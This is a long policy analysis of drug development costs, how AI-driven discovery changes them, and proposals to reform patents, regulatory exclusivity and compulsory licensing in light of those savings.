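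Much of the cash spent on drug development goes to compounds that fail. In a briefing on the same research, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2014) reported that about 60% of compounds moved on from Phase 1, 36% from Phase 2 and 62% from Phase 3, and that regulators approved 90% of those submitted. Together, these rates mean that 11.8% of compounds entering human trials became drugs. The table combines the rates with the paper's average cost of taking one compound through each phase, including the cost of capital.

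| Stage | Compounds needed per approved drug | Cost per compound | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and early animal tests | | | $1,098 million |
| Phase 1 | 8.5 | $50 million | $420 million |
| Phase 2 | 5.0 | $95 million | $480 million |
| Phase 3 | 1.8 | $314 million | $560 million |
| Total | | | $2,558 million |

The first row is the least certain. Companies can't assign most early spending to particular drugs, so the economists estimated it from the ratio of early to clinical spending in company budgets. The cost of capital also raises this row the most, from $430 million in cash, because companies spend that money first.

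Outsiders can't check the survey because the companies' data are confidential. In a 2020 paper, Wouters, McKee and Luyten used public filings instead. Their results appear in *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*. They found usable data for only 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, and most of those 63 came from small and mid-sized companies. The median cost per drug was $985 million and the mean was $1,336 million, but the journal later corrected both figures upward.

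Newer cost estimates are just as far apart. Búza (2026), in *A Drug Has to Answer 5 Questions, AI Made Only One Cheap*, reports that the consultancy Deloitte put the average at $2.67 billion in 2025 for 20 companies with large research budgets, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* gives a median of $304 million for 13 biologics, which includes the cost of failures but not the cost of capital.

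Much of the gap between cost estimates comes from what researchers count. Large companies tend to run more expensive trials, and a few very costly drugs raise the mean well above the median. The choice of interest rate also affects the estimates. Simoens and Huys (2021), in *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, reviewed estimates from $944 million to $2,826 million in 2019 prices. The lowest estimate covered ten cancer drugs from small companies and used a 7% cost of capital. The European drug industry's trade association paid for the review. Tufts CSDD, DiMasi's centre at Tufts University, says it is preparing a new estimate that will include small firms.

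### What AI has made cheaper

AI has mostly cut the cost of finding a molecule, which Santoro (2026) argues in an opinion piece was already the cheap part of drug development. Santoro cites Insilico's claim that it spent about $2.6 million to get from choosing a target to having a candidate ready for safety tests. If each approval takes eight or nine candidates, finding them at that price would cost about $22 million.

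That is far below the $430 million in cash that DiMasi and colleagues estimated for early work, but their figure also includes animal tests, overheads and projects that never produced a candidate. Nobody has published a measurement of how much AI has cut the total early cost per approved drug, so halving it is an assumption, though a reasonable one for an example.

Faster discovery alone would save less than companies' announcements suggest. If AI moved all early spending one year closer to approval without reducing it, the cost of capital would fall by about $104 million per drug, or 4% of the total cost. Larger savings would have to come from spending less or abandoning fewer projects.

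So far, the industry's total costs have not fallen. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, partly because companies took longer to recruit patients and to start the next trial. Búza, a biotech investor, argues that cheap design mainly adds to the number of drugs waiting for trials. The number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 22,940 at the start of 2026, though most of that growth began before AI could have contributed much.

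### How AI-derived drugs do in trials

The most cited trial record comes from Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, who studied 75 compounds that AI-focused companies had taken into trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 compounds with Phase 1 results succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 with Phase 2 results. The Phase 1 rate is well above the usual one, while the Phase 2 rate is about average.

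With only four successes out of ten drugs, the true Phase 2 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The comparison also depends on which industry average is used. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* describes an analysis by the data company PitchBook that compares the same 40% with a current average of 29%, which makes AI look better.

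Insilico's own scientists wrote in their 2025 paper on rentosertib's Phase 2a trial, as quoted by IntuitionLabs, that AI-discovered drugs have had "similar levels of phase 2 trial failure" to other drugs. This was a remark in a trial report rather than a new analysis, and it probably rests on the same few compounds.

Roland has the best newer evidence, because IQVIA verified that each programme used AI. In the latest three years, AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeeded in Phase 1 75% of the time, substantially more often than similar companies' other programmes. Their Phase 2 success was about the same as their peers', and too few had finished Phase 3 to compare. Roland points out that Phase 2 success would have dropped if AI were only getting weak drugs through Phase 1.

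The pattern makes sense because the trials test different things. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase 1 results depend mainly on the molecule, and Phase 2 results on whether acting on the target helps patients. Models trained on large amounts of chemical data can predict Phase 1 results fairly well, but scientists have much less data on which proteins drive a disease.

AI may not deserve all the credit for the Phase 1 results either. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* includes Bender and colleagues' argument that most AI-derived programmes pursue well-understood biology with chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. Zasocitinib, whose target was already well known, fits that description. Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can choose targets, but its Phase 3 results are about three years away.

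If the Phase 1 success rate rose from 60% to 75%, a company would need about a fifth fewer candidates for each approval. By DiMasi's figures, that would save nearly $90 million in Phase 1 and up to $230 million in earlier work, or about an eighth of the total cost per approval. It would save nothing in Phase 2 or Phase 3, because the number of compounds needed there depends on how many fail from Phase 2 onward.

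### Whether AlphaFold has led to more drugs

The release of AlphaFold 2 is a larger natural experiment than the trial record. In July 2021, scientists suddenly had predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins, most of which nobody had solved in a laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared those proteins with ones whose structures were already known. Basic research on the newly predicted proteins rose by an average of 16–25% relative to the others over the years after the release, and the increase had reached 35–40% by 2024.

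Hill and Stein found no significant increase in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins. They counted published experiments that test whether a small molecule binds to a protein. Their estimates are imprecise, and drug companies keep many of these experiments secret, so the study could have missed an increase. Hill and Stein suggest that knowing a protein's structure is not enough to start a drug project, because scientists first have to establish what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease.

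Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, are more positive. They found that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2 as other structural biology papers, and that patents were also more likely to cite them. But citations can show that a paper interested clinicians without showing that anyone started a drug project because of it.

Drug designers may also be using AlphaFold mostly on familiar proteins. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that laboratories deposited 64% more follow-up structures of already studied proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, including many with a drug or another molecule attached. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. Structures with drugs attached should help chemists improve molecules for known targets, but they do little to help find new targets. Three or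 four years is a short time in drug development, so AlphaFold could still lead to new targets.

### A break-even example

Suppose a small-molecule drug is sold for 13 years without generic competition, about the usual period, and earns the same profit each year after manufacturing and selling costs. Suppose also that it earns nothing once generics arrive, and that its total profit is just enough to repay DiMasi's estimated average cost of $2,558 million.

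A dollar earned a year after launch is worth 1/1.105 dollars at launch, a dollar earned after two years is worth 1/1.105², and so on. Over *n* years, a profit of one dollar a year is worth

(1 − 1.105⁻ⁿ) / 0.105

dollars at launch. For 13 years this comes to 6.92. The drug therefore has to earn $2,558 million ÷ 6.92, or about $370 million a year.

If AI halves the cost of early work from $1,098 million to $549 million, the total falls by about a fifth to $2,009 million. That is 5.44 times the yearly profit, so by the formula the company breaks even after *n* = 8.5 years. If clinical success also doubled and the cost of trials per approval halved, the total would be $1,279 million, or 3.46 times the yearly profit, and the company would break even after four and a half years.

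| | Early work | Human trials | Total | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | $1,098 million | $1,460 million | $2,558 million | 13 |
| Early work at half the cost | $549 million | $1,460 million | $2,009 million | 8.5 |
| Trials per approval at half the cost too | $549 million | $730 million | $1,279 million | 4.5 |

Cutting the cost by a fifth shortens the break-even time by a third because revenue from the last years of protection is worth little to the company at launch. The $370 million it earns in year 13 is worth only about $100 million when discounted to launch. Discounting does not reduce the harm to patients who are still waiting for a generic in year 13.

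The result does not depend on whether DiMasi's total is right. If the true cost were half as much, the yearly profit needed to repay it over 13 years would also halve, and the break-even times would stay the same. The split between early work and trials matters more. Simoens and Huys found that trials made up 50–58% of the total in the studies that reported their share. With an even split, halving the cost of early work would shorten the break-even time to about 7.9 years.

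The last row assumes that doubling clinical success would halve the cost of trials, which is a simplification. The most useful improvement would be in Phase 2, where most compounds fail. If twice as many passed, a company would need half as many compounds in Phase 1 and Phase 2, but just as many in Phase 3. Trials would then cost $1,010 million per approval, not the $730 million the row assumes. But the company would also need only half as many candidates, which could halve the cost of early work again, to about $275 million. The total would be $1,285 million, almost the same as in the table. If early costs didn't fall a second time, break-even would take nearly six years.

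There is no evidence yet from trials that AI can double Phase 2 success. The row for early work is closer to what AI may be doing now, though that is also an assumption.

In practice, a drug's profits also take time to reach their peak. If they rose steadily for five years and then levelled off, the break-even times would lengthen to about 9.4 and 6 years, because a shorter period of protection would cut off more of the drug's most profitable years. Rivals that quickly launch similar drugs could lengthen them further, since a company sharing its market needs more years to recover the same cost.

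Protection may already be longer than necessary, even without AI, if the average drug earns more than it needs to in 13 years. *Supplementary protection certificates and their impact on access to medicines in Europe* finds little evidence for the industry's claim that it needs patent extensions to recover its research costs, partly because companies don't publish the costs of individual drugs.

### Drugs that only just pay

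Companies decide on drug projects one at a time, and a change in protection matters most for those that are only just worth doing. Some drugs earn billions of dollars a year and would be profitable with much less protection, but others would barely repay their trials under the present rules.

If AI halved the cost of early work, a company with 13 years of protection would develop any drug that it expected to earn at least $290 million a year, down from $370 million before AI. If legislators then cut protection to eight and a half years, the threshold would return to $370 million. Patients would get generics of the successful drugs four and a half years sooner, but they would lose the drugs expected to earn between $290 million and $370 million a year, which AI had made worth developing.

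The savings from AI can therefore pay for more drugs or for earlier generics, and legislators who want to shorten protection have to choose how much of each. The example doesn't show which is better, because that depends on how many drugs fall between the two thresholds and how much they would help patients compared with existing treatments.

Once a drug has passed Phase 2, the money spent on discovery is gone, so the company weighs only the cost of Phase 3 against the profits it expects. A shorter period of protection could lead the company to drop the drug at that point, even though it had cost little to find.

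The average cost of an approved drug also depends partly on what companies expect to earn. When they expect large profits, they can fund riskier projects and bigger trials, which raises the cost per approval. If AI makes discovery cheaper and protection stays the same, companies may spend the savings on projects that are more likely to fail. The average would then stay high and would not reflect the savings from AI.

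### How research responds to revenue

Economists have tried to measure how many drugs companies stop developing when they expect to earn less. Two of the best-known studies produced very different estimates.

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used changes in the age of the American population to estimate how market size affects drug development. As baby boomers aged, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take expanded, while the market for young people's drugs shrank. Companies could foresee these changes, and no drug could have caused them. When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs of that type rose by about 4%.

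Dubois, de Mouzon, Scott Morton and Seabright used sales in 14 countries to estimate, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), that a 1% rise in expected revenue led to only 0.23% more new drugs. They calculated that one additional drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue.

In the break-even example, cutting protection from 13 years to eight and a half reduces the value of a drug's profits by about 21%. On the lower estimate, companies would then develop about 5% fewer drugs, or two to three fewer a year if the FDA would otherwise approve 50. On the higher estimate, they would develop fewer than half as many drugs as they otherwise would. Forecasts of how many new drugs American price negotiation will prevent also depend heavily on which estimate the forecaster uses.

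The higher estimate is a poor guide to a change that affects every drug. Acemoglu and Linn compared types of drug, so they may have partly measured companies moving money from shrinking markets to growing ones. A general cut in protection would not create a growing market to move to. Their estimate also comes from gradual changes in population, and there is no good reason to think it holds for a sudden drop of a fifth. The lower estimate is more useful, though it is an average over past drugs. Neither study covers a period when AI could supply far more candidates than companies can afford to test. If trial money is now the main limit, research might respond more strongly to revenue than it used to.

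Budish, Roin and Williams studied the length of protection more directly in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), using cancer trials. Patents keep running during trials, so a drug that needs a longer trial has fewer years of protection left at launch. Trials for advanced cancer tend to be short because researchers soon learn whether the drug helps patients live longer. Most patients with early-stage cancer survive for years, so finding this out can take a decade or more.

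The economists found that companies favoured short trials. Cancers of a type and stage with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had about 8.7% fewer trials. Companies might have seen less need for new drugs where patients already did well, so the economists also looked at blood cancers. Regulators often accept earlier evidence for these, such as blood counts, which keeps trials short even when patients live a long time. Higher survival did not reduce research on blood cancers in the same way. All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer had either relied on early evidence of this kind or gone through publicly funded trials.

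Budish, Roin and Williams estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. The estimate depends on strong assumptions about what that research would have found. They also could not fully separate the effect of the patent term from that of investors' impatience, since impatient investors may avoid slow projects however long the protection lasts.

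AI that only speeds up discovery does little about this problem, because most of the delay comes after the company files its patent. A shorter patent term would make it worse. The hypothetical drug in the earlier timeline has ten years of its original patent left at approval, and a drug that took 16 years from filing to approval because it needed a longer trial would have four. If every patent were four years shorter, the first drug would have six years left and the second would have none, so the second would have only its regulatory exclusivity and any patent extension.

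## Should protection be shorter or take a different form?

Legislators in most countries cannot shorten drug patents to make AI's savings bring generics sooner. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that led India to patent drug molecules, requires every member except the least developed to offer 20-year patents in all fields of technology, with only limited exceptions. Canada once let generic makers stockpile copies during a patent's last six months so that they could start selling when it expired, but Durvasula and Ouellette point out that a WTO panel ruled against even this in 2000.

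TRIPS also forbids discrimination between fields of technology. No panel has decided whether drugs found with AI are a separate field, but a shorter patent for them would violate the 20-year minimum term anyway.

Governments have more freedom over the protection they have added to the basic patent. TRIPS does not require patent extensions or say how long regulatory exclusivity must last. Without extensions, patent protection for the example drug in the earlier timeline would end in year 20, four years sooner in the United States and five in Europe. Some American trade agreements require extensions and at least five years of exclusivity for new drugs, so countries that have signed one have less freedom. Ending extensions would also hurt drugs with long trials.

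Most proposals for reform therefore concentrate on regulatory exclusivity, which starts at approval and so does not shrink when trials take longer.

### Protection that follows investment

For decades, drug companies have told governments that drugs are becoming slower, riskier and more expensive to develop, and that protection must grow to match. Governments mostly agreed, and protection kept rising, a pattern the scholar Peter Drahos called an "IP-ratchet". Christopher Garrison, a legal adviser on intellectual property, applies the companies' reasoning to AI in *Pharmaceutical patents and data exclusivity in an age of AI-driven drug discovery* (Medicines Law & Policy, 2025). He argues that if AI makes development cheaper, faster and less risky, the same reasoning means that protection should fall.

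The logic is fair, but total costs have not fallen yet. Durvasula and Ouellette cite evidence that these costs have been roughly stable since at least 2000, which also undermines the claim that companies need ever more protection.

Garrison also considers what would happen if AI made many drugs unpatentable, either because no human invented them or because they became obvious. Companies might then ask legislators to relax patent law. He suggests governments could instead base protection and prices on how much a company invested, which might also give non-profit developers more opportunities.

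He offers this only as a general direction. In one version, a regulator would audit what a company spent on a drug and grant enough exclusivity for it to recover that spending plus a fixed return. By the formula in the break-even example, a drug that cost $1 billion and earned $300 million a year would get a little over four years, or just under two if AI had halved the cost.

The regulator would first have to decide how to count the cost of failed compounds. By DiMasi's figures, taking one compound through all three phases of trials costs $459 million, but trials cost $1,460 million per approved drug because most compounds fail. A regulator that counted only the successful compound would repay less than a third of the cost per approved drug. If it counted failures too, companies would try to attribute as many of them as possible to their best-selling drugs.

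The scheme would also weaken the incentive to save money, because a company that used AI to cut its costs would lose the savings by getting shorter exclusivity than a wasteful rival. The regulator could avoid this by basing exclusivity on average costs for similar drugs, so a company with lower costs would keep the difference. But companies keep most of their cost data confidential, so the law would have to require them to report it.

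### Shorter exclusivity for drugs that AI made cheaper

Some lawyers have suggested linking protection directly to AI. In 2020, Kimball, Ragavan and Vegas asked whether biologics still needed the 12 years of exclusivity thought necessary in 2008, given that technology was making drugs cheaper and faster to develop. Kimball worked for the American generic makers' trade association. *AI (Re)Defining Pharmaceutical Exclusivities* (2022) made a similar case for shorter exclusivity, especially for biologics, on the ground that AI and other technologies had already made trials faster and cheaper. Later evidence has not supported that premise. Roland found no fall in development times by 2025.

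The most specific proposal, in Villarreal's *AI in Pharmaceutical Research and Development* (2026), is that Congress create tiers of regulatory exclusivity based on measurable efficiency gains from AI. Drugs with larger gains would get shorter exclusivity, so patients would get generics and biosimilars sooner. The company would still have reason to develop the drug because its own costs would have fallen.

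This avoids the 20-year rule because regulatory exclusivity is not a patent, but for the same reason it would often have no effect on pills. The invented drug's American patent far outlasts its basic exclusivity, so cutting the exclusivity from five years to three would make no difference unless the patent failed. AI-discovered drugs may be the most likely to lose their patents in disputes over inventorship or obviousness, so the tiers would mostly penalise companies that had already lost their main protection. The tiers would have more effect on antibodies such as Generate's GB-0895, which may depend more on exclusivity than on patents.

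The gains would also be hard to measure, because nobody knows what a particular drug would have cost without AI. When Insilico claims to be faster than traditional methods, it is comparing its own projects with an industry average. A regulator would need to estimate how long Insilico's chemists would have taken to find rentosertib by older methods, and most of the evidence would come from the company.

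Congress already sets different terms for different kinds of drug. Biologics have longer exclusivity than small molecules, and WVU Today's *WVU legal scholar makes case for equal protection among different medication classes* (2025) points out that they also get four more years before Medicare can negotiate their prices. A rule for AI-discovered drugs would have the advantage of not affecting other drugs, including those for diseases where AI has helped little. But unlike a biologic, an AI-discovered drug can't be identified by examining it in a laboratory.

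Regulators would therefore depend on what companies told them, and companies already leave AI out of most of their drug patents. A penalty would give them another reason not to disclose it. A company like Nimbus could describe its work on zasocitinib as ordinary computational chemistry, which would be partly fair. Companies might also publish less about their methods, leaving scientists without accounts as detailed as Insilico's paper on rentosertib.

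Shorter protection for AI-discovered drugs might lead some companies to avoid useful AI tools. In the break-even example, the thirteenth year of protection is worth about $100 million at launch. If using AI meant losing that year, the company would be better off not using a tool that saved it less than that. Patients could then wait longer for a drug, even though the rule was meant to help them.

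A better way to share the savings from AI would be to shorten exclusivity for all new drugs once average costs had clearly fallen. Companies would have no reason to hide their use of AI, and those that used it well would keep any savings beyond the average. But companies would drop some projects on diseases where AI had not made research cheaper.

### Protecting trial data instead of the molecule

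Syed (2025), in *Does Pharma Need Patents?*, proposes replacing patents on all drugs, AI-discovered or not, with regulatory exclusivity. He treats a new drug as two separate pieces of knowledge, the compound itself and the trial evidence that it is safe and works.

Companies find compounds through many fairly cheap steps, and only about one candidate in a thousand reaches human trials. Trials are less risky but cost far more. Syed estimates that they make up about 70% of total costs, which matches their share of cash spending in DiMasi's study. Including the cost of capital lowers DiMasi's figure to 57%.

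Since generic makers can rely on the originator's trials, Syed concludes that the trial evidence is what needs protection, and that patents protect it only indirectly. He thinks many companies should be free to search for compounds at the same time, but considers it wasteful to repeat expensive trials of the same drug.

Under his proposal, a company whose drug won approval would choose between its patents and a revised form of regulatory exclusivity. It could choose exclusivity even if it had never filed a patent. To stop a rival from testing the same drug first, the FDA would also grant "testing exclusivity" when human trials began. When the exclusivity after approval ended, the trial data, which generic makers now rely on but can't see, would become public.

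Syed would base the length of protection partly on a drug's benefit. The FDA already rates new drugs as priority or standard according to whether they seem to offer a significant improvement. By his count, 452 of the 885 new drugs it has approved since 1990, just over half, were standard. He would give these less protection, except for drugs that finished within about two years of the first of their kind, because their makers were probably racing to invent them rather than copying.

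Syed's proposal would help with several problems that AI creates for patents. A company would not need to prove that a human invented the molecule, and it could develop a drug that was obvious or had already appeared in a computer-generated list. Companies would then have much less reason to abandon the good but unpatentable compounds that Roin described.

Testing exclusivity could still leave drugs undeveloped, as Freilich and Rai fear early patents could. A start-up with a good AI model might begin small trials of several molecules just to reserve them, then run out of money. The FDA would need deadlines for moving to the next phase and a way to pass the right to someone else.

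The ratings would also matter more than they do now, even though the FDA makes them before doctors have used a drug widely. Zasocitinib should reach the market more than four years after Sotyktu, outside the two-year window, so its protection would depend on its rating. Weaker protection would discourage some useful competitors of this kind.

Syed does not say how long exclusivity should last, but he warns against basing it on what the average drug gets now, because that assumes the present system works well. Congress took a similar approach for biologics when it settled on 12 years of exclusivity. Economists paid by originators had proposed 12 to 14 years, roughly the protection they said patents gave small-molecule drugs, while economists paid by generic makers had proposed five.

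### One term of exclusivity for each drug

Durvasula and Ouellette also want regulatory exclusivity to replace drug patents, but they explain more fully how to set its length. They build on the MODDERN Cures Act, a bill that had 95 sponsors in 2013, almost evenly split between the parties. It would have given 15 years of exclusivity to drugs for unmet medical needs. In return, companies would have given up the right to enforce their patents against generic makers after the 15 years. Congress never passed the bill and dropped a similar provision from a larger health law in 2016.

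They use a simple model to compare possible terms. A company develops a drug only if its expected profit covers the cost of bringing it to market:

p × t × π ≥ c

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* the years of exclusivity, *π* the yearly profit and *c* the cost of trials, manufacturing and other steps before sale. The drug's expected net benefit to society is:

W = p × [t × (1 − δ) × v + (T − t) × v] − c

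The yearly value to patients, *v*, is the extra health the drug provides over existing treatments, priced at $100,000 for each added year of life. The drug stays useful for *T* years. During exclusivity, patients lose a fraction *δ* of the value because some of them can't afford the drug.

Durvasula and Ouellette apply the model to four hypothetical drugs. Each has a 10% chance of success and a useful life of 20 years, and its value to patients is 30% lower during exclusivity.

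| Drug | Health gain per patient per year | Value to patients per year | Cost to bring to market | Yearly profit | Exclusivity needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | $8,500 million | $300 million | $800 million | 3.75 years |
| B | 1.2 | $3,600 million | $600 million | $500 million | 12 years |
| C | 0.5 | $500 million | $200 million | $750 million | 2.7 years |
| D | 0.1 | $200 million | $400 million | $800 million | 5 years |

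Drug D would be profitable but not worth having. Even if every patient could afford it for all 20 years, its expected value would be 10% of $4 billion, or $400 million, which only equals its cost. Any period of exclusivity makes it a net loss to society. Durvasula and Ouellette would therefore grant exclusivity only to drugs that improve health by a minimum amount. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude only D, while a threshold of 1 would also exclude C, which is worth having.

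A simple threshold would still lead to mistakes. If D helped 100,000 patients a year instead of 20,000, it would be worth developing, but the threshold of 0.5 would still exclude it.

Five years of exclusivity would be enough for companies to develop A and C, two of the three eligible drugs. Ten years would be worse than five, because patients would wait longer for generics and companies would still not develop B. Fifteen years would lead companies to develop B, which has an expected net benefit of $4.98 billion. The ten extra years of high prices for A and C would cost patients an expected $2.7 billion, which is less than the benefit from B, so 15 years would be better than five.

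The model leaves out the return investors need while they wait for profits, which matters a great deal for B. With a 10% chance of earning $500 million a year, B has an expected profit of $50 million a year. At the 10.5% return used in the break-even example, even an endless income of $50 million a year is worth only $476 million, less than B's $600 million cost. Fifteen years of exclusivity would be enough only for investors satisfied with a return of just under 3%. Real drugs like B would need higher prices, cheaper trials or public money.

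If AI doubled the chance of trial success to 20%, B would need six years of protection by the model's method rather than 12, and D would become worth having. Cheaper discovery alone would make no difference in the model, because *c* covers only the later steps. Legislators would need to revisit any fixed term as success rates changed.

### What 12 years would mean in practice

Durvasula and Ouellette suggest 12 years of protection as a starting point for discussion, which is about what the average small-molecule drug gets now. They also consider a shorter term that companies could extend by producing more evidence of benefit. Sachs (2024), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, put the usual effective patent life at about 12 years from approval, and at 14 to 15 for the first drug of its kind. With a 12-year term, patients would mostly gain certainty about when generics would arrive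 and savings on litigation, rather than earlier generics for the average drug.

A 12-year term would make some patients wait longer for generics. It would have brought generics of the asthma drug Singulair two years sooner but delayed those of the lung drug Esbriet by four years.

Companies would choose whichever system gave them more protection. Makers of drugs that now have less than seven years without generic competition would gain at least five years by joining, while makers of drugs that have more than 20 would stay out. The law professor Scott Hemphill made this objection to the MODDERN Cures Act, saying its 15 years of protection would be "a floor, not a ceiling".

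Forcing every company to join would probably breach TRIPS, and companies could also argue that the government was taking their property without compensation. Durvasula and Ouellette would instead make staying out expensive:

- **Other benefits:** A company that kept its patents would lose the existing regulatory exclusivities, and perhaps research tax breaks.
- **Public purchasing:** Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, could favour drugs in the new system. It could refuse to cover the others or negotiate their prices much earlier.
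- **Patent standards:** The patent office and the courts would stop applying looser tests to drugs than to other inventions.

Federal health programmes account for over 40% of American spending on prescription drugs, so Durvasula and Ouellette expect nearly every company to join if selling to those programmes required it. Under their proposal, companies could fall back on patents if a later government cut exclusivity sharply. An FDA unit that already settles exclusivity disputes would handle the difficult cases.

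The plan is sensible only if Congress passes these conditions along with the new exclusivity. Granting 12 years of exclusivity without them would lengthen protection for drugs with weak patents and leave the strongest monopolies unchanged. This is a serious risk because legislators would find it easier to offer companies a new right than to restrict what Medicare buys.

The FDA would also have to judge a drug's benefit with little evidence, since for many drugs that evidence comes years after approval. It would then have to choose which treatments to compare the drug with. If it used those available at approval, a company that finished its trials slightly late might get little protection for a good drug. If it used those available when trials began, the company would have less reason to hurry.

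### Paying for cost or for benefit

Rewarding health benefit seems better than rewarding investment, because it gives companies no reason to spend more than they need to. But it can give the longest protection to a drug that needs the least. Drug A is by far the most valuable of the four and needs less than four years to break even, and a cheap cure found with AI could be much like it. If A succeeded and got 12 years, patients would lose $2.55 billion in value for each extra year.

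For this reason, benefit is probably a better test of whether a drug should get exclusivity than of how long exclusivity should last. Legislators could set one standard term for drugs that pass the test and shorten it if average development costs fell. They could give extra years to drugs that need unusually long trials, such as drugs to prevent cancer, because regulators can check a trial's length much more easily than a company's use of AI.

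### The industry's reply

The industry and its allies say weaker protection would reduce research. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) argues that governments should make research more productive, partly through AI, instead of controlling prices or weakening intellectual property. Kristina Acri, an economist quoted in the Berkeley Policy Institute's *Op-Ed on Regulatory Exclusivity for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, calls regulatory exclusivity "a load-bearing incentive" rather than a windfall. Carver told the House Judiciary Committee that complaints about companies piling up patents rest on flawed data and that major changes to patent law would threaten research.

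The evidence supports a moderate version of this reply. Zhao studied antibiotic development after the GAIN Act, a 2012 law that gave some new antibiotics five more years of regulatory exclusivity. He attributes the law's effects on development to the larger market that companies expected. The effects were greater for drugs with older patents, which relied more on exclusivity. Companies therefore respond to the length of protection, but the size of the response is disputed, and the smaller of the two estimates discussed earlier is more useful.

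Shorter protection and less certain protection also need different remedies. Regulatory exclusivity could be more predictable than patents, especially for drugs found with AI. The law firm Goodwin, in *AI Drug Discovery Tests the Limits of Patent Law* (2025), warns that unclear patent rights in AI-designed drugs threaten companies' returns. A fixed 12 years of exclusivity would remove much of that doubt. Congress could limit the damage from a shorter term by applying it only to drugs that had not yet entered human trials, so that companies could plan for the change before spending the most money.

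Congress shows little sign of making a change this large soon. AMCP (2026), the American association of managed-care pharmacists, reports that a House Judiciary subcommittee discussed drug patents in June without advancing a bill, though its chair encouraged members to look for changes that could lower prices.

A narrower reform, changing only the three-year exclusivity for new versions of old drugs, would be easier. A company can earn this exclusivity by running new trials, whether or not patients benefit much. Koblitz, Karst and Wicks (2026), in *FDA Guidance Sheds (Some) New Light on 3-Year New Clinical Investigation Exclusivity*, say that the exclusivity encourages companies to develop follow-on products and new uses. Syed would give more protection to important improvements and less to minor ones. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropic organisation, also wants Congress to amend the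 three-year rule to reward meaningful innovation, a change the FDA has requested. The change would not conflict with TRIPS's patent rules, and it would give the FDA practice in linking exclusivity to benefit.

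## When can a government let others make a patented drug?

TRIPS prevents most governments from shortening drug patents, but it lets them override individual patents by issuing compulsory licences. A compulsory licence allows a generic maker to produce the drug without the patent owner's consent, but it must pay the owner a royalty. The owner keeps the patent and can still sell the drug.

### The conditions in TRIPS

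WTO members set the conditions in Article 31 of the TRIPS agreement. A government must consider each licence on its own merits, so it can't override the patents on a whole class of drugs at once. The generic maker must first have asked the patent owner for permission on reasonable commercial terms and failed to get it within a reasonable time. Governments can skip that step in an emergency, or when the drug is for public non-commercial use, such as supplying public hospitals.

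The licence cannot be exclusive and must mainly serve the country's own market. The patent owner must receive "adequate remuneration", and a court or other independent authority must be able to review both the licence and the royalty. If a court or competition authority has found that the owner broke competition rules, the government can drop the requirements to negotiate with the owner first and to supply mainly the home market.

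Article 31 does not limit the grounds for a compulsory licence, so a government can issue one without an emergency. WTO members confirmed this in the Doha Declaration of 2001, which also lets each country decide what counts as an emergency. African members had asked for the clarification because of political pressure on South Africa over its lawful use of TRIPS (Boston University, 2025).

### What happened to prices

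Four licences show how much prices can fall.

| Country | Drug | Year of licence | Originator's price | Generic price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Efavirenz, for HIV | 2006 | About 1,500 baht a month | About 800 baht |
| Brazil | Efavirenz | 2007 | $1.59 a pill | About $0.45 |
| India | Sorafenib, for liver and kidney cancer | 2012 | 280,428 rupees a month | 8,880 rupees |
| Colombia | Dolutegravir, for HIV | 2024 | 450,000 pesos a month | 15,000 pesos |

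The price fell by nearly half in Thailand, by 72% in Brazil and by 97% in India and Colombia. Brazil was already paying a low price for a patented drug because in 2001 it had won a large discount on efavirenz from Merck by threatening a compulsory licence. In 2007 Merck offered to cut the price by a further 30%, but the government refused because Thailand was paying less. Brazil bought Indian generics at first, and a public laboratory began supplying its own version in 2009.

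In India, the generic maker Natco asked Bayer for permission to copy sorafenib, and Bayer refused. The patent office then granted a licence, partly because the drug reached only about 2% of the patients who needed it and most of the others could not afford it. The office set the royalty at 6% of Natco's sales, and an appeal board raised it to 7%.

A 7% royalty would give Bayer about 620 rupees for each month of treatment that Natco sold at 8,880 rupees. A royalty of 4% of Bayer's own price would have been 11,217 rupees, more than Natco charged for the drug. The price used to calculate a royalty can matter more than the percentage. Thailand set its royalty on efavirenz at 0.5% of the generic's price, and Brazil set its royalty at 1.5% of the generic's price.

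Indian officials refused later requests for licences on a leukaemia drug and a diabetes drug, and judges are now hearing similar demands from patients. In September 2026, the Kerala High Court asked the national government to consider using its patent powers for costly life-saving drugs. The case began with a patient who wanted affordable access to ribociclib, a Novartis breast cancer drug, according to IANS's *Kerala HC urges Centre to examine patent powers for cancer drugs* (2026). The judge called the decision a matter of policy and did not order a licence. On 4 December the court agreed to hear an appeal, and the judges asked whether the constitutional right to life entitles patients to cheaper patented medicines, according to Jennath's *Can A.21 Be Invoked To Seek Patented Medicines* (2026).

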